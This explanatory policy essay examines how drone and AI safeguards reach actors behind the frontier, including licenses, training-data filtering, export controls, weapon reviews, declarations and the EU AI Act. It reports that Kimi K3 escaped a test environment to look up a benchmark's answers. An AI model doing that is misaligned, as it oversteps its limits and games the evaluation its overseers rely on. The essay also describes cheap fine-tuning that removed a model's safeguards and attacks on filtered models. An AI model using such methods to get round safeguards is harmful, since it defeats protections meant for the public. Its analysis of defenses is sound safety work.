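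DJI told VICE News that geofencing "was never intended to enforce laws". A group could also switch brands, since many drone companies had no geofencing, according to VICE. A geofenced zone also applies to everyone inside it. Several sides in Syria and Iraq, including government forces, flew DJI Phantoms, so any pilot who obeyed the restriction was at a disadvantage against one who did not.

A company can remove a safeguard that depends on its software whenever it wants, and DJI has since done so even where the safeguard worked best. It no longer blocks flights over airports and military bases, according to Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*.

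### DJI's withdrawal from Russia and Ukraine

Euronews (2022) reports that in March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, wrote to DJI's chief executive that Russian forces were using its products to "navigate their missiles and kill civilians". DJI rejected the claim but admitted it had seen footage of what appeared to be Russian soldiers using its drones. Caixin's *Drone-Maker DJI Temporarily Stops Doing Business in Russia and Ukraine* (2022) reports that Ukraine wanted DJI to ground the drones Russia's military was using. A no-fly zone over Ukraine could not have done this, because it would have grounded Ukrainian drones too.

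On April 26 DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine. Its public notice (DJI, 2022) mentioned only a review of "compliance requirements in various jurisdictions". A spokesperson told Caixin that the requirements included China's Export Control Law. *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia* (Gordon, 2022) quotes a more principled explanation, that the company "abhors any use of our drones to cause harm". Both motives may have been real, but DJI had no doubts about whether its drones worked, so the suspension was not a case of frontier caution.

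Drones that DJI had already sold could still fly after the suspension, and DJI's shops and dealers in other countries stayed open. Volunteers and traders could buy drones there and take them to either army, and both sides kept using them in large numbers. The suspension probably made drones somewhat more expensive and slower to arrive, which is a bigger obstacle for a family buying one for a soldier than for a government with a procurement budget.

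### What a license can do

The developer of an open-weight model can attach a license that forbids certain uses. Meta's ban on military use did not stop Chinese military researchers from building ChatBIT on a Llama model. To enforce such a ban, a developer has to discover the violation, identify the violator, find a court with jurisdiction over them, and collect damages or make them stop. Violations are hard to discover because a downloaded model sends nothing back to its developer. Meta learned about ChatBIT only because the researchers published a paper, and even then it had no practical way to sue an institute of the Chinese armed forces.

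The more someone could lose by violating a license, the more it deters them. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of catching a violator and winning $5 million in damages. A company with $50 million in seizable assets would lose $500,000 on average, a hobbyist with $5,000 in assets would lose $500, and a foreign army or armed group would lose nothing. The company might also lose investors and customers. These numbers are invented, but the differences between users would remain with any plausible ones.

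A license that bans military use may exclude some of the users who are most likely to test a system properly. An established arms company will have lawyers who read the license, and it will either obey it or negotiate an exception. The armies and militias that most worried the developer will use the model anyway.

Licenses can still limit services built on a model, because a company that sells access to it is easy to find and has assets to lose. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 under a restrictive license, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. But a hacker running a private copy can ignore that license, and a user who dislikes its terms can choose another model, such as DeepSeek's R1, whose license allows military use.

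### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Safeguards built into a model are copied along with it, so they do not depend on courts or customs enforcement. The usual safeguard is to train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, which changes its responses but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Anyone with the weights can undo this with a little more training on examples in which such requests are answered. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with about $500 of fine-tuning, and the model kept nearly all its abilities.

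Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Further training then has nothing to uncover, so an attacker has to find the material and teach it to the model.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with information related to biological weapons. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers first searched the documents for suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", and about 92% passed.

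In the stricter version, the researchers discarded every document that failed, or 8.42% of those in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase and restored the harmless ones, so only 4.96% of that phase's documents were discarded. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

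The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions on biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. On the original test, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance in this format. Filtering did not appear to lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

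To imitate an attacker, the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, in up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the model's parameters. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps. One earlier safeguard they tested for comparison, *circuit breaking*, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text. It failed quickly even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning did not affect the filtered models.

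Ten thousand training steps still take little computing power. The attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle would be finding good training data. The developers of the dataset used in these attacks reported spending more than $200,000 on it and on related datasets and tests. A state could easily pay that and supply its own experts, but most individuals could not.

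### What filtering cannot remove

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a summary of a research paper along with each question, the models answered well. A software agent that searches the web could find such material by itself, though the model would then add less danger, because a person could have done the same search. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using supplied text, so it complemented filtering, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. Teaching the models false biology did not improve on filtering.

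The experiments used small models that were weaker than the best open-weight models of their size, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. It is uncertain how well the method would work on a much larger model, which might infer missing facts from related ones.

Filtering also seems to work poorly against harmful tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts appear in only a small share of documents, whereas a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive or comply with harmful requests. In another experiment that Nexairi describes, researchers trained a "student" model on keyword-filtered outputs from a model with an unsafe tendency to delete things. The student still deleted things 100% of the time, compared with 5% for an ordinary model.

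Filtering knowledge out of a model is of limited use against the failures of immature systems. An agent that deletes the wrong files is using an ordinary skill badly, and its developer cannot remove the skill without making the agent useless. The same is true of drones. Software that guides a delivery robot has to recognize trucks and people, so developers have no separate body of military knowledge to leave out.

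### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot applied filtering to hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Governments were already worried about its predecessor, Kimi K3, whose joint British and American evaluation appears in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, TechInformed reports. K3's safeguards did not block the work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

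Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training. As Moonshot scaled up that training, the model became steadily better at hacking, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it to hack. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in two later stages of training. It removed that material from both stages before the open release but kept general coding tasks. This was less thorough than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, which started at the beginning of training.

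Moonshot measured the effect by asking models to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the target run code of the model's choosing.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

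The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. A hacker who can easily try many targets will hardly notice the difference between success rates of 81% and 90.5%, and one who does can download DeepSeek's model instead. By this measure, Moonshot's restraint lowered the success rate available to users of open-weight models by at most 4.8 percentage points.

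AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim as not releasing weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a narrower goal than making the model harmless. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and argues that open models help organizations find weaknesses in their own software. If every open-weight developer kept to the same limit, defenders would always have some time with a better model before attackers could download an equivalent, but three months is not long for a hospital with old computers and a small staff to fix its software.

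Moonshot chose to weaken its own product, which suggests that companies behind the frontier are not always less careful than the leaders. It may have had reasons other than caution, since the American government was already accusing it of using banned chips. A week before the announcement, China had also proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates or alters malware, and restricting tools that use AI to find software flaws. It is unclear how such rules would treat a general coding model that is also good at hacking.

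Removing a model's knowledge of hacking also does not stop it from misbehaving. Constantin reports that in August K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Having less knowledge of hacking might make such an escape harder, but it would not reduce the incentive to attempt one.

### Who each measure reaches

The measures below are listed from widest reach to narrowest. Each rating is a judgment, based on the cases above, of how much the measure hinders an actor who wants to get around it.

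| Measure | Companies | States under sanctions | Armed groups | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Strongly | Somewhat | Strongly | Strongly |
| Export controls on data-center chips | Strongly | Strongly | Only through the models they download | Only through the models they download |
| No-fly zones in drones | Strongly | Hardly | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Export controls on small boards | Strongly | Somewhat | Hardly | Hardly |
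| Suspending drone sales | Somewhat | Hardly | Hardly | Somewhat |
| Model licenses | Strongly | Not at all | Not at all | Hardly |

Filtering ranks first because it needs no cooperation from the user, but the ratings in that row depend on every developer of a sufficiently capable open-weight model filtering thoroughly. If even one doesn't, anyone can use that developer's model instead, as DeepSeek's higher score illustrates. A state can also pay experts to restore the missing knowledge.

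Controls on data-center chips come next because a sanctioned state cannot easily hide a large computing center or replace its chips. Armed groups and individuals never buy such chips, so the controls affect them only by delaying the models they later download. No-fly zones follow because they stop people who lack the skill or motivation to alter a drone. Most hobbyists fall into this category, but a group with its own workshops does not.

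Export controls on small boards and suspensions of drone sales mostly raise prices. A $249 board is still cheap for a military drone even if smuggling triples its price, so these measures matter less than they would for a weapon that had to be expensive. Licenses rank last because they work only on those who can be sued, and few of the actors who have used immature weapons can be.

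## Laws, declarations and assistance that bind or help the user

Laws and treaties depend on the cooperation of those they restrict, especially states that no court can punish. They are therefore most likely to work where an actor behind the frontier has its own reasons to comply. Filtering a model's training data depends less on cooperation, because it can restrain people who never agreed to it.

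### Reviewing new weapons

International law already requires many states to examine a new weapon before they use it. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state may not field a weapon whose use would be prohibited in all circumstances, and it must restrict how its forces use a weapon that would be prohibited only in some.

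More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to review weapons. Others may review theirs in secret, but most parties probably ignore the duty.

Russia, Ukraine and China have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and Article 36 of that treaty requires them to review whether new weapons are lawful. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Iran have not joined, although the United States and Israel conduct reviews anyway. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects a rule that binds every state. Armed groups must follow the basic rules on sparing civilians, but Article 36 applies only to states.

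No outside body checks the reviews. While drafting the protocol, some governments proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons, but the idea did not attract wide support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). A state can assign reviews to a standing committee or a single official, and it can keep the results secret. SIPRI (2017), a Swedish peace research institute, notes that Article 36 gives no concrete guidance on how to organize a review. SIPRI published a collection of national procedures to encourage more states to start conducting reviews.

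An Article 36 review would probably not have prevented the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. An honest reviewer could have approved the AI Molniya for attacks on military vehicles in open country and forbidden its use in cities. The Russian military would still have had to obey that restriction, and it was already attacking gas stations with ordinary drones. Article 36 is more useful for a government that wants to obey the law but does not know how its new weapon will behave.

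### What a review of a learning system would need

A reviewer has to foresee what a weapon will do in its normal or expected use. The Lieber Institute article, by the legal scholars Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, explains why this is difficult with machine learning. Often nobody can explain how the software gets from an image to a decision, and its makers keep changing it. The makers may also hold most of the performance data, and contracts or trade secrets can prevent them from sharing it with the military.

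The law allows a commander in the field to conduct a review with a legal adviser, but Buchan doubts they would have the technical knowledge to review a complex AI system. That matters in a war like Ukraine's, where small units try out new drones quickly.

The number of tests a reviewer needs depends on how rare mistakes must be. To be 95% confident that the software mistakes fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones, the reviewer needs about 300 independent tests without a mistake. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no mistakes in *n* tests would be 0.99^*n*, which first falls below 5% at 299 tests. At the same confidence level, a perfect record in ten launches, like the one reported for the TFL-1, is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

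If each test used up a $480 drone, 299 tests would cost about $144,000. Testing the recognition software on recorded video would be far cheaper, but the recordings would have to resemble the place where the drone will fly. The results may also no longer apply after the makers retrain the software, as Ukrainian companies often do. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) draws on reviews of cyber weapons, which also change over time, to consider when a learning system needs a new review.

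A poor army has a selfish reason to run some of these tests, because they show which drones miss their targets. It has less reason to pay for tests on civilian vehicles unless the civilians at risk are from its own country, as they often are for Ukraine.

### Declarations that fewer states sign

SIPRI notes that since 2023 policymakers have paid increasing attention to military AI in general, as well as to autonomous weapons. The United States issued a Political Declaration on the subject in February 2023. *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes Mallory Stewart, then the State Department's senior arms control official, as saying that better data analysis from AI could help commanders avoid unintended attacks and reduce civilian casualties.

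Under the declaration, states should review and test their military AI and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and bans nothing. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but Russia and China had not.

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, has also lost support. China endorsed the statement from the 2023 summit in The Hague. More than 60 countries, including the United States but not China, signed the one from Seoul in 2024. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its final text. The United States, China, Russia and Israel refused to sign.

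The text they refused was also non-binding. It called for human oversight, risk assessments, robust testing and openness about how armies make decisions with AI, according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026). The article argues that the American and Chinese refusals made other countries more hesitant. If so, the leaders discouraged laggards from accepting safety standards, whereas the usual worry is that laggards will undermine careful leaders.

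The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept it. Human approval of targets fits fairly well. When jamming cuts the link to a drone, an army that insists on approval cannot strike with it, while an enemy that doesn't can still attack.

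An army can benefit from testing its weapons even if its enemy does not test. The American Switchblade drones that failed under Russian jamming in Ukraine had not been tested enough. An agreement limited to testing should therefore be easier for a laggard to accept than one on human control, but it would also change less, because armies have reasons to do much of the testing without an agreement.

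### Two more years of talks in Geneva

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties must all agree to any decision. On November 21, 2026, after more than ten years of discussion, the parties decided to draw up an international instrument over the next two years.

States agreed to UN talks aimed at regulating "killer robots" by 2028, but left open whether the resulting instrument will be legally binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Some countries also objected to the word "negotiate", so the final text uses "elaborate" instead, AFP's *Countries open path towards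 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports.

The conference president, Julien Thoeni, told AFP that the next stage should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it only regulates. Countries still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. Even a clear definition would be hard to enforce for small drones, because software determines whether the same drone waits for a person to mark a target or chooses one itself. An inspector could count the drones in a warehouse, as with missiles, but could not tell which mode their owners would use.

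This field also changes a lot in two years. Russia was using drones with modems in mid-2025 and drones with no means of communication by that autumn.

Some observers want the supporters of binding rules to negotiate a treaty elsewhere without waiting for everyone to agree, as governments did with antipersonnel landmines in 1997. More than 160 countries joined that treaty, although the United States, Russia and China never did. But in 2025, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania announced their withdrawal. They feared a Russian attack and had come to think they might need the weapon, though none of them was behind in resources or reckless. A small country facing invasion could reach the same conclusion about autonomous drones.

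### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding and covers companies anywhere in the world that offer AI in the EU. It exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, such as targeting software that a European company makes only for armies. The Act's preamble leaves these systems to international law, which includes Article 36 and any rules that come out of the unfinished talks in Geneva.

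The Act covers general-purpose models, including open-weight ones. Developers that release a model under a free license and publish its parameters are exempt from some documentation requirements, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They lose the exemption if the model poses a *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

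A standard estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters active for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. V3 scored almost as well as GPT-4o on some tests, and DeepSeek built R1 on it. The European Commission can still decide to classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but the classification isn't automatic.

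The Act places even fewer duties on people who alter a model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used for the original training. The fine-tuning for ChatBIT, which used perhaps one 20,000th as much text as the original training, would fall far below that limit, as would the $500 of fine-tuning that removed the safeguards from Kimi K2.5.

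A company like Moonshot has a reason to comply with the EU AI Act if it wants European customers, since the Commission can restrict a model's sale or fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A hacker with a private copy has no such reason, so the Act does little to make his software safer before he attacks someone, though the attack may break other laws.

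### Rules for the leaders only

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026, covers even fewer actors. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

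1. Internal controls monitor what models can do during training and use, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that the companies already followed several of the practices. The accord also commits them to meet regularly and set standards. Others could copy those standards, but the accord gives Moonshot, DeepSeek and the developers of OpenClaw no reason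 to.

An earlier American policy excludes developers behind the frontier. In August 2026 the Trump administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes as models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. The framework would never cover a developer that always stayed four months behind, even if its newest model matched one the framework had covered four months earlier. A fixed threshold like the EU's would eventually cover that developer.

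Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the administration did not publish the framework and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about it. The standards cannot guide companies that have not seen them.

Rules that apply only to leaders could also help laggards catch up, depending on how much the rules slow the leaders. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models three laboratories racing through a dangerous period of AI development. Each spends half its computing on making models more capable and gets through the period in 18 months. If a rule cut that share to a quarter, a laboratory would need only 22.1 months, because its growing supply of computers would make up for part of the cut. This delay of about four months would erase the average lag of open-weight models, if their developers ignored the rule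 and did not depend on the leaders for progress.

A lighter rule would make little difference, since cutting the share from 50% to 45% in the same formula delays a laboratory by only about 18 days. The accord does not limit research, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. It could still reduce danger by making companies work harder on safety. But even if every laboratory had to spend 25% of its computing on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. Coordinating their speed would lower it to 4.1%.

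These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not measurements. Gan finds more generally that restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a rule for all of them. In the baseline case, though, its rivals also slow down somewhat, which is less gloomy than the view that they will do the work it gives up.

Gan also finds that the laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, because none could then get ahead. In practice, publication would also give those discoveries to foreign rivals. A leader could instead share some of its knowledge with one rival and ask for something in return.

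### Trading knowledge for restraint

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager analyze this kind of bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. In their model, two states research AI, and one is ahead. Ordinary discoveries bring steady benefits but sometimes cause accidents that hurt both states. At some unknown point, one more discovery will produce a transformative technology that benefits the winner and harms the loser.

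Under the bargain, the laggard stops its own research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, the race resumes for good. If both comply, the leader is sure to win, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments and it shares only what it has already tested.

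The bargain can fail if the laggard is too close or too far behind. In one example, both sides keep it when the gap is two discoveries. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. At three or more, the leader is so far ahead that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Making defeat less harmful does not help in this example, because the leader then fears a race too little to share its discoveries, whatever the gap.

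Paying the laggard to stop racing can be less reliable than sharing knowledge with it. If the leader pays, the laggard falls further behind every year, until it is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its promise. Stafford and Trager find that, under some conditions, such bargains can survive even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is secretly doing research.

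Their main historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that only prohibited the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without the weapons objected, including several that could have built them within a decade. The final text of 1968 promised these countries access to peaceful nuclear technology. Today nine states have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them.

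Some historians doubt that the treaty was really a bargain of this kind, and protection by nuclear-armed allies also discouraged many countries from building their own weapons. Some studies also find that countries that received civilian nuclear help became more likely to pursue weapons, which is a serious warning about sharing technology with both civilian and military uses.

Small autonomous drones are a poor fit for such a bargain. The leader must have something the laggard wants and cannot easily get elsewhere, but anyone can download software that recognizes trucks. The laggard could also break its promise by changing a few lines of code. Hobbyists and hackers are too numerous to bargain with. The bargain would better suit a state that depends on an ally for satellite images or air defense, since the ally could withdraw them if the state broke its word.

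### Locks, test data and conditions on aid

A leader can also share safety technology without asking the recipient to give anything up. Since the 1960s, the United States has fitted many of its nuclear weapons with *permissive action links*, locks that prevent anyone without the right code from arming them. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that American officials considered giving the technology to Pakistan after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They decided that legal restrictions prevented it, but the United States gave Pakistan other help with nuclear security. Pakistani officials also suspected that American equipment might contain a secret switch to disable their warheads.

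An army could have the same suspicion about safety software for its drones. An ally that can stop a drone from attacking a hospital may also be able to stop it from attacking anything. Recipients would be more likely to trust the software if they could inspect its code, but an enemy could also inspect the code to find ways to fool the software.

Test data avoids some of this problem. Several countries could pay for a large collection of battlefield video that includes ambulances, civilian cars and decoys, and a neutral laboratory could run a company's software on it and report the mistakes. A small company could then afford the hundreds of tests that a serious review needs. The laboratory would have to keep the videos secret, because companies could otherwise train their software on the answers or use the collection to build better targeting systems.

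Countries behind in AI could also contribute by sharing test ranges. In 2025 Ukraine began inviting foreign companies to test weapons under real wartime conditions, including jamming that few Western ranges can reproduce. Ukraine could ask the companies for safety results in return. But testing at the front exposes people to weapons that may not work, so trials of target selection should take place on a range with no civilians nearby.

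Donors have more leverage through military aid than through a declaration, because they can stop sending aid. When the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023, Ukraine promised in writing not to fire them into cities and to record where it used them. Donors could ask for similar promises about autonomous drones, or pay only for models that have passed an independent test. Some governments already pay Ukrainian manufacturers directly, so they could apply these conditions to drones made in Ukraine too. The Fourth Law believes high standards make it easier to work with foreign partners, which suggests that some manufacturers would accept such conditions.

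Conditions on aid affect only actors that depend on donors who care how their aid is used. Russia does not get its AI chips from a government that asks how it will use them. Many armed groups depend on a state, often Iran, that could impose conditions on them but has given little sign of wanting to.

### When safer weapons lead to more attacks

All this help could increase total harm if it leads armies to use autonomous weapons more, which is the risk compensation that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe described. If better software halves the number of civilians killed per strike, total deaths still rise when the number of strikes more than doubles. In general, if the software reduces deaths per strike by a fraction *r*, the benefit is lost once the number of strikes grows by *r*/(1 − *r*). That means 25% more strikes for a 20% reduction, and five times as many strikes for an 80% reduction.

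This calculation assumes that the additional strikes do not replace anything worse, such as artillery fire on a village.

Helping an army is safest when it already uses such weapons heavily, as Ukraine's does with terminal guidance. A government that is still hesitating may benefit more from test data than from improved software, because it could decide to wait if the results are poor. Since good results could encourage it to go ahead, the tests would need to cover the towns and roads where it might use the weapon.
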